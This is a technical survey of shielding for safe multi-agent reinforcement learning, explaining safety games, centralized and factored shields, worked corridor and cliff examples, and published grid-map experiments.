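# Centralized, factored and decentralized shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning

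## Background: shields, safety games and several agents that learn at once

Shielding makes a learning system follow a safety rule both during and after learning. A shield is a finite-state machine that checks each action an agent proposes against the state of the environment, and allows only actions after which the agent can still follow the rule forever. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the environment, so its guarantee does not depend on how well or how fast the agent learns.

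Constructing a shield for a single agent is standard. When several agents act in the same time step, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do, and researchers have tried three arrangements. A centralized shield checks the actions of all agents together. Factored shields divide the state space into regions, and each shield checks the agents in its region. A decentralized shield gives each agent its own shield, built so that any combination of individually allowed actions is safe. All three are based on the theory of safety games.

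### Learning with one agent and with several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The agent tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

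This scheme doesn't prevent harm during training. An agent learns about the penalty for collisions by colliding, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. The risk can also continue after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may choose an unsafe one.

With several agents the model becomes a Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write it as a tuple (N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ), where N is a finite set of n agents, S is a finite set of states that all agents observe, and Aⁱ is agent i's set of actions. In each time step the agents' chosen actions form a joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). The transition function P(s, a, s′) depends on the whole joint action, and so does the reward Rⁱ(s,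 a, s′). Each agent has its own reward, so agents may share a goal, oppose each other, or do some of both. Each agent learns a policy πⁱ from states to probabilities over its own actions, but how well that policy performs depends on the other agents' policies.

The simplest way to train such a group is to let every agent learn alone, treating the others as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, for instance, each agent estimates the long-run return of only its own actions in each state. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, so the convergence proofs for a single learner, which require a fixed environment, do not apply.

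At the opposite end, one controller sees everything and chooses the joint action. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the compromise that most current methods adopt. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including the other agents' policies and the true state. During execution, each agent acts only on what it can observe, without communication. MADDPG, one of the algorithms in the experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, works this way, and during training each agent models the other agents' policies from their observed actions. A shield must also work during execution, so it cannot rely on information available only during training.

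### From a safety rule to a game

Safety rules can be stated precisely in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends "and", "or" and "not" with the time operators X ("at the next step"), G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The most common safety rule is G ¬unsafe, "always not unsafe". Formally, a rule is a safety rule if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the robot eventually reaches its goal" is not, because the robot may still arrive however long it has wandered.

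A standard procedure translates any safety rule in LTL into a safety automaton, a finite machine with a start state, a transition function δ and a set F of safe states. At each step the automaton reads one letter and moves according to δ. A run satisfies the rule if it never leaves F. Each letter is a pair (l, a) of a label l, which summarizes the environment's state, and an action a. An observer function f assigns a label to every environment state, usually from a far smaller set L. The rule "always not unsafe" needs only two automaton states, one for "no violation so far" and one for "failed".

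Rules that depend on past events need a more complex automaton. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The automaton for this rule must track the time since the last switch as well as the water level.

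The abstraction describes how water behaves, which the rule does not. It is a second automaton over the same letters, and it describes which sequences of labels and actions the environment can produce. It can be very coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning that it accepts every sequence the real environment can generate. For the tank, it needs the bounds on the flows but can leave out how much energy the heater uses, which the agent has to learn.

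The product of the two automata is a safety game. Its states are pairs (q, q_M), with q from the rule's automaton and q_M from the abstraction. In each round the environment picks a label l, the agent answers with an action a, and both automata read (l, a) and move. The agent loses if the rule's automaton ever leaves F, unless the environment produces a sequence that the abstraction excludes. In that case the agent wins, because it only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. For the water tank, the product has 602 states once all failures are merged into one error state and all breaches of the model into one winning state.

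### Solving the game

Some states break no rule, but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation later. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. As a small numerical example, suppose a vehicle is on a road with d cells left before the edge (from 0 to 12) and has a speed v between 0 and 3. In each round the environment first picks "calm" or "gust". The vehicle then brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 within the limits, and moves forward by its new speed. A gust pushes a moving vehicle one cell further. The vehicle loses if it has to move more cells than remain. The game has 13 × 4 = 52 states on the road, plus one for having fallen.

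To solve it, start from the safe states and delete every state in which some move of the environment leaves the agent without a safe answer. Then do the same again with the smaller set:

W₀ = all safe states

Wₖ₊₁ = { g in Wₖ : for every label l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wₖ }

Stop when a round deletes nothing. The set that remains is the winning region W, the states from which the agent can stay safe for ever. For the vehicle, each round amounts to a minimum distance for each speed:

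| Speed | Cells needed at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

A vehicle at speed 3 with four cells left can brake to speed 2. If a gust then carries it three cells, it is still on the road with one cell left, so round 1 keeps the state "speed 3, four cells left". But round 1 deletes the state "speed 2, one cell left", because even if the vehicle brakes to speed 1, another gust would carry it two cells and off the road. Round 2 therefore deletes "speed 3, four cells left" as well. A third round changes nothing, and 45 of the 52 states remain.

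A checker that tests only whether the next state is on the road would fail here. At speed 2 with six cells left, it would let the vehicle accelerate, because two cells would remain even in a gust. From there, even the hardest braking could not guarantee that the vehicle stays on the road.

Every state in W has, for every label, an action that leads back into W, so an agent that starts in W can stay there. From every deleted state, the environment can force a violation within a bounded number of rounds. The method is therefore correct, and W is the largest set whose states all have such actions, called the greatest fixed point of the deletion step. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) restates this characterization and the standard algorithm. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states instead of rechecking everything in each round, so it takes time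 linear in the number of states and transitions.

Papers differ on whether the agent or the environment moves first. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, the agent chooses a direction before the wind acts, so a state is dangerous if for every action there is some wind that leads to a bad outcome. In the cliff example, a vehicle at speed 2 with eight cells left can safely accelerate in calm air, reaching speed 3 with five cells left, but only if it sees the wind before choosing. The winning region is the same 45 states for either order, but the agent has fewer safe actions when it moves first.

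### The shield and what it does to learning

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware. Proving a complex circuit correct may be infeasible, so they attach a small component that monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary. One of their examples is a traffic light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads may never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass directly from one road to the other. Their tool built a shield for these rules in a fraction of a second. The controller's complexity does not affect this time because the construction does not use the controller.

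Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning. Their shield keeps track of the current game state g. When it receives the label l, the allowed actions are

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) in W }

and once an action has gone through, the shield moves to the next game state. Because g is always in W, the allowed set is never empty. In the water tank the resulting shield opens the valve when the level gets too low, and it refuses to open it above 93 litres: an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

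A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-posed shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Pre-posed shielding needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-posed shielding works with any algorithm, even with a fixed policy that has finished training, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that overwriting actions can slow exploration and obscure the connection between an action and its reward.

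When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent receives the reward for the substitute. For the unsafe action itself, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent record either a penalty, so that it learns to avoid the action, or the same reward as the substitute, on the grounds that the shield will always replace the unsafe action with a safe one anyway. With either option, the shield must stay in place after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. They also let the agent rank several actions, of which the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for more than one action per step.

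In their experiments on a 15 by 9 grid world with a moving opponent, the only variant that found the optimal path ranked three actions and recorded no penalty. Variants with a penalty, or with a single proposed action, settled on worse routes. This is one small environment with a table-based learner, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general. The safety results were more consistent. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, shielding prevented violations without affecting the score. Each shield with a reported computation time took at most about two seconds to compute.

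The shield should also interfere minimally, blocking an action only if it could endanger safety. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this property by constructing, for any blocked action, a different environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A safe shield based only on the abstraction must therefore block the action. A coarse abstraction reduces permissiveness, the number of safe actions that the shield leaves available, because it cannot rule out bad outcomes that the real environment would never produce.

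A shield can be both fully safe and maximally permissive when the rule is absolute, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can be both when the rule only caps the probability of harm. In their counterexample, the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a risky action that certainly leads to harm, and the rule allows a failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action in only one state, whichever it is, keeps the rule, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. A shield sees only the state the agent reached. If it allows both risky actions, it is unsafe, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that kept the rule.

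Even an absolute guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the abstraction omits something that matters for safety, such as a wind stronger than any it allows for, the shield can allow a fatal action. Building the model also takes effort and expertise, which is one reason few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) instead see the main obstacle as the lack of software that connects shield computation with standard learning tools. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes pre-posed and post-posed shields inside the widely used Gymnasium interface, but it handles only small state spaces, and support for the PettingZoo library's multi-agent environments is still future work.

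### What several agents add

In principle, the construction extends to a team without any change. The label summarizes the joint state, the agents answer with a joint action, and the method for solving the game stays the same. The first difficulty is the size of the game. One vehicle on the cliff road gives 52 states and 3 actions. Five vehicles, each with its own position and speed, give 52⁵ (about 380 million) states and 243 joint actions in each state. Solving the game takes time linear in its size, but its size grows exponentially with the number of agents, which limited the first shields for whole teams between 2019 and 2021. If the rule depends only on the distance between two vehicles, the label can keep just that distance, which makes the game smaller.

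Shield design also depends on what the agents and the shield must know when the agents act. Suppose two vehicles reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. It is safe for either vehicle to cross while the other waits, or for both to wait. Each vehicle's "go" action is therefore part of some safe joint action, but if each relies on that alone, they meet in the middle. A single shield that sees both proposed actions can hold one vehicle back, but it must communicate with both at every time step. Work in 2022 on separate shields for each agent addressed the setting without such communication. In that setting, someone has to decide in advance which vehicle gives way, and that vehicle then waits even when the other is not trying to cross.

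## 2019 to 2021: one shield for the whole team

Shields for several agents first appeared in work on enforcement, which aimed to keep finished controllers from breaking a shared rule. Three systems from 2019 led up to the shields for learning teams, although none protects agents while they learn.

*Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) attaches one shield to a whole group of controllers, such as warehouse drones. The shield reads every controller's output and corrects the combination when it would break a specified rule. Several corrections are usually possible, so the designer assigns each one a cost and the synthesis minimizes the worst-case cost. Computing a shield took 5 to 18 minutes for two agents on a small grid and 1.8 to 3.7 hours for three drones, depending on how long a run of wrong outputs the shield had to allow for.

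Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the single precomputed shield with a separate enforcer for each agent, computed at runtime. Each agent exchanges its next few planned moves with nearby agents. When two plans collide, the lower-priority agent searches for a detour around the plans of higher-priority agents. An agent drops in priority once it reaches its goal, so every agent eventually gets top priority. With 60 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, resolving a detected collision took at most 102 seconds of computation, summed over all agents.

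*MAMPS* (multi-agent model predictive shielding; Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) gives every agent a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. At each step it simulates the team's learned actions and checks whether the agents could still stop safely afterwards. If not, it switches the endangered agents to their backups and simulates again, because a braking agent may get in another's way. The method assumes known, deterministic dynamics. In tests with three and four agents, it kept every agent safe in all 500 episodes, and its agents often reached their goals ten times as frequently as under a version that made everyone brake whenever one agent was in danger.

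### The construction

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced shielding into the training of a team. Their shield is post-posed, meaning that it checks the agents' proposed joint action at each time step and, if that action is unsafe, sends a safe one to the environment instead. All agents then receive the rewards for the executed joint action.

They build the safety game as for a single agent, from one automaton for the environment and one for the rule. Each letter (l, a) now combines the label of the joint state with a joint action. For a team of rescue robots, they suggest, low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build the environment automaton. If this automaton has the states Qᵉ, and the safety automaton has the states Qˢ, of which those in Fˢ are safe, then the game has the states Qᵉ × Qˢ and the safe states

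F = Qᵉ × Fˢ

The game starts in g₀, the pair of the two automata's start states, and its transition function δᵍ updates the states of both automata at once. Solving the game as before gives the winning region W.

The definition of F omits a condition from the single-agent version by Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the agent wins whenever the environment departs from the abstraction. In the multi-agent version, whether a game state counts as safe depends only on whether the safety automaton is in a safe state. Read literally, this would let the environment win in the first round by picking a label that means "two agents have collided". The construction therefore needs either the missing condition or a restriction to labels that the environment automaton permits. The paper's worked example follows such a restriction.

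ElSayed-Aly and colleagues write the shield as a Mealy machine, a finite machine whose output at each step depends on both its current state and its current input. Its states are the game states, its input is a pair (l, a) of a label and a proposed joint action, and its output is the joint action to execute:

λ(g, (l, a)) = a, if δᵍ(g, l, a) is in W

λ(g, (l, a)) = ā, otherwise, where δᵍ(g, l, ā) is in W and ā differs from a for as few agents as possible

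δ(g, (l, a)) = δᵍ(g, l, λ(g, (l, a)))

The last line updates the machine's state using the executed action, not the proposed one. If it used the proposed action, the machine's state would no longer match the real team's after the first correction.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis objected in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that such a shield needs instantaneous communication with every agent, which is unrealistic in many environments.

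### Changing as few agents as possible

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues keep the single-agent condition of minimal interference and add a condition for teams: when the shield corrects a joint action, it must change the actions of as few agents as possible. Suppose four agents have five actions each. Of the 624 alternatives to an unsafe joint action, 16 change one agent's action, 96 change two, 256 change three and 256 change all four. The shield must choose one of the 16 if any of them is safe.

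Similar ideas appeared in 2019. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' cost functions counts the agents whose output the shield changes, and Zhang and colleagues look for the largest number of agents that can keep their learned policy. Finding that number exactly means searching through 2ᴺ combinations for N agents, so their algorithm switches agents step by step and may let fewer agents keep their learned policy than the maximum possible.

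The minimum-cost shield accounts for costs over a longer period than the 2021 shield. It minimizes the worst-case total cost over a whole deviation period, which lasts from the first correction until the shield and the agents agree again. Suppose the shield can resolve a conflict by overriding one agent for three steps or two agents for one step. The totals are 3 and 2, so the minimum-cost shield overrides two agents. A shield that minimizes the number of changes in each step separately would override one agent for three steps.

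Neither count determines which agent the shield overrides, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also define a fair shield. If the shield can infinitely often correct an error either with or without changing a given agent's action, then on infinitely many of those occasions it must leave that agent's action unchanged. They compute such a shield by adding two flags per agent to the game state, one recording that the shield had this choice and one recording that it overrode the agent. The 2021 shield has no fairness condition, so it may override the same agent every time.

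That affects learning because whenever the shield changes agent k's action, the algorithm gives agent k a penalty, a fixed negative amount c. Agents whose actions pass unchanged get no penalty. Melcer and colleagues explain that the learner records this penalty for the action the agent proposed, much as a single shielded agent can. But an action can be unsafe only in combination with another agent's action, and then the shield's choice of correction determines which agent is penalized. An agent that the shield regularly selects will learn to be timid, while its equally responsible partner learns nothing about the conflict.

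### Why no violation can occur

The safety proof follows any run of the shielded team. Let s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … be its joint states and executed joint actions. Let f(s) be the label of state s, and let q₀, q₁, q₂, … be the game states the shield passes through.

The start state q₀ = g₀ lies in W. If it did not, the environment could force a violation against any team, and no shield would exist.

If qᵢ lies in W, some joint action leads back into W whatever the label, and the shield outputs only such joint actions. So qᵢ₊₁ also lies in W, and by induction every later state does.

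Every state in W is in F = Qᵉ × Fˢ, so the safety automaton's component of each qᵢ is in Fˢ. These components form the automaton's run on the letters (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), … that the real team produces. Since this run never leaves the safe states, the team never violates the formula.

The proof covers both cooperating agents and agents with opposed goals, since the shield can override all of them. Like the single-agent guarantee, it depends on a conservative abstraction, and it also requires the shield to receive the true label and all proposed actions in time. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues study the effect on learning only through experiments.

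### Two agents in a corridor

The running example is a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. The reward is 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and −1 for a collision. The label is the distance d, blue's cell number minus orange's, so d starts at −1. The rule is an LTL formula that forbids d = 0 at all times. It also forbids three joint actions when d = −1 and their mirror images when d = 1.

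A move changes d by blue's step minus orange's step. From d = −1, the nine joint actions lead to these distances:

| | Orange left | Orange stays | Orange right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue left** | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **Blue stays** | 0 (forbidden) | −1 | −2 |
| **Blue right** | 1 (forbidden) | 0 (forbidden) | −1 |

If the agents propose (stay, left), orange would move into blue's cell. The shield replaces this with (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty of −1. With (right, left), the agents would pass through each other. The formula has to list this swap explicitly because d jumps from −1 to 1 without being 0. It also lists (stay, left) and (right, stay), although the case of distance 2 shows that it doesn't need to.

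Suppose blue is in cell 2 and orange in cell 4, so d = −2, and the agents propose (right, left). Both would arrive in cell 3. The formula forbids no actions at d = −2, so a checker that compared each proposal with the formula would allow the move, and the violation would occur at the next step, when the label is 0. Solving the safety game prevents this a step earlier. The move leaves the safety automaton in a safe state, but the environment's next label is 0, and every joint action then violates the rule. The first round of deletion therefore removes that game state from the winning region, and the shield blocks the joint action that leads to it.

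Here the shield only needs to change one agent's action. It can hold blue or orange in place, send blue back to the left, or send orange back to the right. These four corrections tie under the rule of fewest changes, so the choice among them is arbitrary, and so is which agent gets the penalty.

The corridor also shows how a coarse label can make a shield block safe actions. Suppose an agent that walks into the end of the corridor stays where it is. With blue in cell 1 and orange in cell 2, the joint action (left, left) leaves blue in place and moves orange on top of it. The same joint action is harmless in the middle of the corridor, yet the distance is −1 in both cases. A shield based only on distance must therefore block (left, left), and likewise (right, right), whenever the agents are adjacent. Otherwise the abstraction ignores the walls and the guarantee fails at the ends. Adding the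 agents' positions to the label would solve this but make the game larger.

### How fast the game grows

In the grid maps used in the experiments, each agent has five actions: stay, up, down, left and right. Two agents therefore have 25 joint actions, and four have 625. If a map has 230 free cells, two agents can occupy 230² = 52,900 joint positions, and four can occupy 230⁴, or about 2.8 billion. A solver that examines every joint action in every joint position must check about 1.3 million combinations for two agents and about 1.7 trillion for four. The safety automaton multiplies these counts by its number of states.

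Using relative positions as the label only partly offsets the growth in joint positions as agents are added. Two agents on an open 20 by 20 grid have 160,000 joint positions but only 1,521 relative ones. Four agents have about 881 million relative arrangements. The label removes only the position of the group as a whole, which is roughly one agent's share of the exponent, so the count still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

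ElSayed-Aly and colleagues synthesized every shield in their paper within two minutes on an ordinary desktop processor with 16 GB of memory, using the synthesis tool Slugs, but on the four maps they could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents. Raju and colleagues put the limit of centralized synthesis at four agents on a 5 by 5 grid. They estimate that the game for three agents on such a grid has about 10¹³ states if agents exchange plans of five moves, while one agent's search for a detour needs a graph of 30 nodes. Because their estimate includes the exchanged plans, it overstates the computation needed for a shield that checks only the next action, but the game for that shield also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

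The limit on the number of agents depends on how much detail the abstraction discards. The three drones of Bharadwaj and colleagues fly in three dimensions, but each chooses among only 17 precomputed trajectories between a few dozen points. Their game still had between about 42,000 and 750,000 reachable states, compared with at most 3,456 in the same paper's two-agent grid game, and its size is why synthesis took hours.

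### Four maps and two learners

The experiments use four grid maps, named ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Melo and Veloso on agents that interact only in a few places. Two agents start at different cells, each with its own target. An agent receives a reward of −1 for a valid move, −10 for walking into a wall, −30 for colliding with the other agent, and +100 for reaching its target. An agent that has arrived stays put, and the episode ends when both have arrived. Every result is an average of 10 independent runs, each with 1,000 training episodes followed by 10 evaluation episodes. During evaluation the agents still take a random action 5 percent of the time.

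Before testing any shield, they raised the collision penalty in the reward step by step to see whether that alone would prevent collisions. They did this for independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the other, and for CQ-learning, in which agents take each other into account only in states where they have detected a conflict. With independent Q-learning, no penalty reliably removed collisions from the evaluation episodes, and higher penalties made the agents take many more steps to their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some agents stopped trying to reach their targets to avoid the risk. CQ-learning did much better. Its collisions fell quickly even at a low penalty, but they did not reliably reach zero. This is a strict test because agents sometimes acted at random during evaluation, so a policy without a shield had to keep enough distance to avoid collisions even then, whereas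 a shield also corrects unsafe random actions.

The main comparison used the standard penalty of 30. Each cell gives the rounded results of independent Q-learning, CQ-learning, and CQ-learning with the centralized shield, in that order:

| Map (fewest possible steps) | Average steps | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | 30.4 / 8.7 / 7.0 | −10.2 / 89.5 / 93.9 | 20.3 / 0.4 / 0 |
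| Pentagon (10) | 46.6 / 11.0 / 12.1 | −19.2 / 89.0 / 88.4 | 11.6 / 0.2 / 0 |
| MIT (18) | 20.8 / 42.9 / 28.4 | 77.3 / 30.4 / 73.9 | 0 / 0.9 / 0 |
| SUNY (10) | 34.8 / 14.0 / 12.0 | −160.2 / 84.8 / 88.4 | 72.6 / 0.3 / 0 |

The collision figures must be totals for the ten evaluation episodes of a run, because 72.6 collisions in a single episode on SUNY would lower an agent's reward by more than 2,000 points, which does not fit an average reward of −160. So unshielded CQ-learning collided between 2 and 9 times in 100 evaluation episodes on each map, while the shielded version never collided in evaluation or training. Factored shields, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested on the same maps, also prevented every collision.

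The shield seems to have improved learning on three of the four maps. On ISR and SUNY the shielded agents reached their targets in fewer steps and with slightly higher rewards. On MIT they took 28 steps instead of 43 and earned more than twice the reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable, and their training curves are consistent with this, since the rewards of unshielded CQ-learning dip lower from run to run. On Pentagon the shielded agents needed about one more step. The table has no measure of spread, so it's hard to read much into the small gaps on Pentagon and SUNY.

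Independent Q-learning was the simplest method and by far the worst on the other three maps, but on MIT it had no collisions, came within three steps of the optimum and earned the highest reward. The paper does not explain why. CQ-learning may have had too few episodes to learn its larger table of values, since MIT has the longest routes of the four maps and CQ-learning without a shield still took more than twice the necessary number of steps after training. Whatever the reason, part of the shield's success on MIT came from correcting a learner that did worse than the baseline. It would have been informative to test independent Q-learning with the shield, which the construction allows, but the paper reports no results for this combination.

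The proof predicts that there will be no collisions, so the experiments mainly confirm that the abstraction matched the grid and that the software was correct. They are a weaker test of the safety game, because collision avoidance on a grid hardly needs one. Both agents can avoid a collision by staying where they are, so every state without a collision belongs to the winning region. A checker that computes the next positions and rejects shared cells and swaps would block exactly the same joint actions. Raju and colleagues compared their enforcers with a centralized shield for two agents on a 5 by 5 grid and found identical behaviour with a one-step lookahead. The water tank and the vehicle near the cliff are harder because an action can make failure unavoidable several steps before it happens. None of the four maps contains such a situation.

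Experiments with two agents also cannot show how corrections spread. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots side by side, where the middle one is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot to its right will run into it, so that robot must brake too, while the one on the left can carry on. A centralized shield would handle this case correctly because it checks the corrected joint action. But experiments on these maps could not measure how often such chains occur among learning agents, or how much they reduce reward, because adding a third agent already made the shield impossible to compute.

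## 2021: several shields, each responsible for a region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also proposed factored shields to overcome the two-agent limit of their centralized shield. Each factored shield checks only the agents in its region or about to enter it, so the size of its safety game depends on how many agents can gather in one place, not on the total number on the map.

Later papers use the terms differently. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) calls these regional shields decentralized because no single shield covers the whole map. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "factorisation" to mean splitting a centralized shield into one shield per agent.

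### Dividing the map

The six-cell corridor has two shields, a left shield for cells 1 to 3 and a right shield for cells 4 to 6. The designer chooses such regions by hand, using knowledge of the problem. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues left automatic methods for choosing the regions to future work.

The construction of each shield follows the centralized one, with a smaller label and a different set of actions. In the corridor, the label gives the cell number of each agent, or ∞ for an agent outside the region. Each shield has a fixed number of places, k, and any agent can take any place. If A is the set of all the agents' ordinary actions, the joint actions in one region are

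(A ∪ {join, leave})ᵏ

An agent "joins" or "leaves" by crossing a border. Because the places are not tied to particular agents, the designer can compute the shield once, before training, for whichever agents arrive.

On a grid with five ordinary actions, each place in a shield has 7 possible actions. If the shield covers a 3 by 3 block, each place also has 10 possible positions, the nine cells and "outside". A shield with two places therefore has 100 × 49 = 4,900 combinations of positions and actions to check, and one with four places has about 24 million. A map of 230 free cells needs at least 26 such blocks, or about 620 million combinations with four places each, compared with 1.7 trillion for a centralized shield over four agents. The count still grows exponentially with the number of places, reaching about 576 trillion for a single block with eight places, so the method helps only where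 few agents gather in the same region.

The definition has only one "join" action, which is enough in the corridor because each region has a single entrance. A 3 by 3 block has entrances on all four sides, and the label ∞ doesn't show which one an arriving agent is using. A designer would have to add a separate "join" for each entrance or make the shield account for every possible entrance. The paper does not describe how its experiments handled this.

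### One time step

At each time step, the algorithm assigns agents to shields, runs the shields, and reconciles their outputs. Suppose blue is in cell 3, orange is in cell 4, and a third agent, green, is in cell 5. All three propose to move left.

In the first phase, the algorithm looks up each agent's region and checks whether its proposed action crosses a border. Blue's move stays inside the left region and green's stays inside the right region, so the algorithm passes each action unchanged to that region's shield. Orange would cross from cell 4 to cell 3, so the algorithm assigns it to both shields, passing its action to the right shield as "leave" and to the left shield as "join".

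In the second phase, each shield checks its own agents. The left shield receives "left" from blue and "join" from orange. Blue would end in cell 2 and orange in cell 3, so the shield approves both. The right shield receives "leave" from orange and "left" from green. It has to replace green's action with "stay", because the left shield might refuse orange's move, which would leave orange in cell 4.

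In the third phase, the algorithm compares the answers for each agent that has two shields. If they are still "leave" and "join", the agent makes the move it proposed. If either shield has changed its answer, the agent takes a default action, which is "stay" in the corridor. Orange has both approvals, so it moves. Any agent whose executed action differs from its proposal receives the penalty c, as under a centralized shield.

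If blue proposes to stay in cell 3 instead, the left shield refuses orange's request, and orange stays in cell 4 although the right shield has approved its departure:

| Case | Agent | Proposal | Left shield's answer | Right shield's answer | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing accepted | Blue (cell 3) | left | left | | left |
| | Orange (cell 4) | left | join | leave | left |
| | Green (cell 5) | left | | stay | stay |
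| Crossing refused | Blue (cell 3) | stay | stay | | stay |
| | Orange (cell 4) | left | stay | leave | stay |
| | Green (cell 5) | left | | stay | stay |

When the left shield refuses the crossing, blocking green prevents a collision with orange. When it allows the crossing, green loses a step and is penalized for a move that would have been harmless. A centralized shield with enough information about the three positions would have let all three agents move at once. The right shield has to block green in both cases because it does not have the left shield's decision when it checks green. Xiao and colleagues describe the same delay, which led them to design shields that merge when agents come close.

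Factored shields permanently block some safe moves. For example, four agents might stand around the corner where four blocks meet, one in each block, and all try to move one cell clockwise. They would neither share a cell nor swap places, so a centralized shield could allow the move. Factored shields would refuse it at every step, because each agent would be entering a cell whose occupant might not leave.

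Region size determines how often this happens. If every region were a single cell, no agent could enter a cell that was occupied at the start of the step. Larger regions have fewer borders but need larger games, and a single region covering the whole map gives a centralized shield.

### Why the combination is safe

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove safety by going through the cases that can occur in a time step.

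If no agent crosses a border, each shield outputs a joint action that is safe in its own region. The proof's conclusion, that all these actions together are safe for the team, holds only if every possible violation lies within one region. Collisions meet this condition because two agents in the same cell are in the same region. But a rule that agents must keep one empty cell between them can be broken across a border. If blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4, on opposite sides of a border, each shield has only one agent in its region and detects no violation. Such a rule would need overlapping regions, or shields that also receive the positions just outside their borders.

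If both shields approve an agent's crossing, the move is safe for the agents in the region it leaves and in the region it enters. This holds even when two agents try to swap places across the border. If blue proposes to move right while orange proposes to move left, the left shield receives "leave" from blue and "join" from orange. If the shields treated every departure as certain, both would approve the swap, and the agents would pass through each other. The shields prevent this by allowing for refused departures, so the left shield can't admit orange to cell 3 while blue might still be there.

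If the receiving shield refuses an agent entry, the agent stays where it is, and the other agents in its current region must still be safe. The proof relies on the design of that region's shield, which approves a joint action only if the game stays in the winning region whether a departing agent leaves or has to stay.

The proof does not cover the opposite case, in which the receiving shield approves the arrival but the other shield refuses the departure. This is harmless for collisions, because an agent that fails to arrive only leaves a cell empty. It would matter for a rule that some agent must always guard a region, since the shield might let the guard leave because it has approved a replacement that never arrives.

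The coordination phase also restricts how a shield may correct a conflict. Suppose blue and orange try to swap, and the left shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, as a centralized shield does. It could send blue left to cell 2 and admit orange to cell 3, which changes only blue's action. In the same step, the right shield could cancel blue's "join" and approve orange's "leave". Orange would then have both approvals and would enter cell 3. But because blue's request to cross failed, the coordination phase would overwrite its new action with "stay", and the two would collide in cell 3. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the shields as replacing unsafe actions with the default action, which avoids this, but in their passage on synthesis they write only that the factored shields are computed in a similar way to the centralized one.

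### Inertia and full regions

At a border between regions, the shields rely on a default action that is safe at any moment. "Stay" is such an action on a grid where agents stop instantly, but not when agents have inertia. In the particle environment that Xiao and colleagues used, actions control acceleration, so an agent that takes "stay" keeps moving at its current velocity. They added a "brake" action, but a faster agent needs a longer distance to stop.

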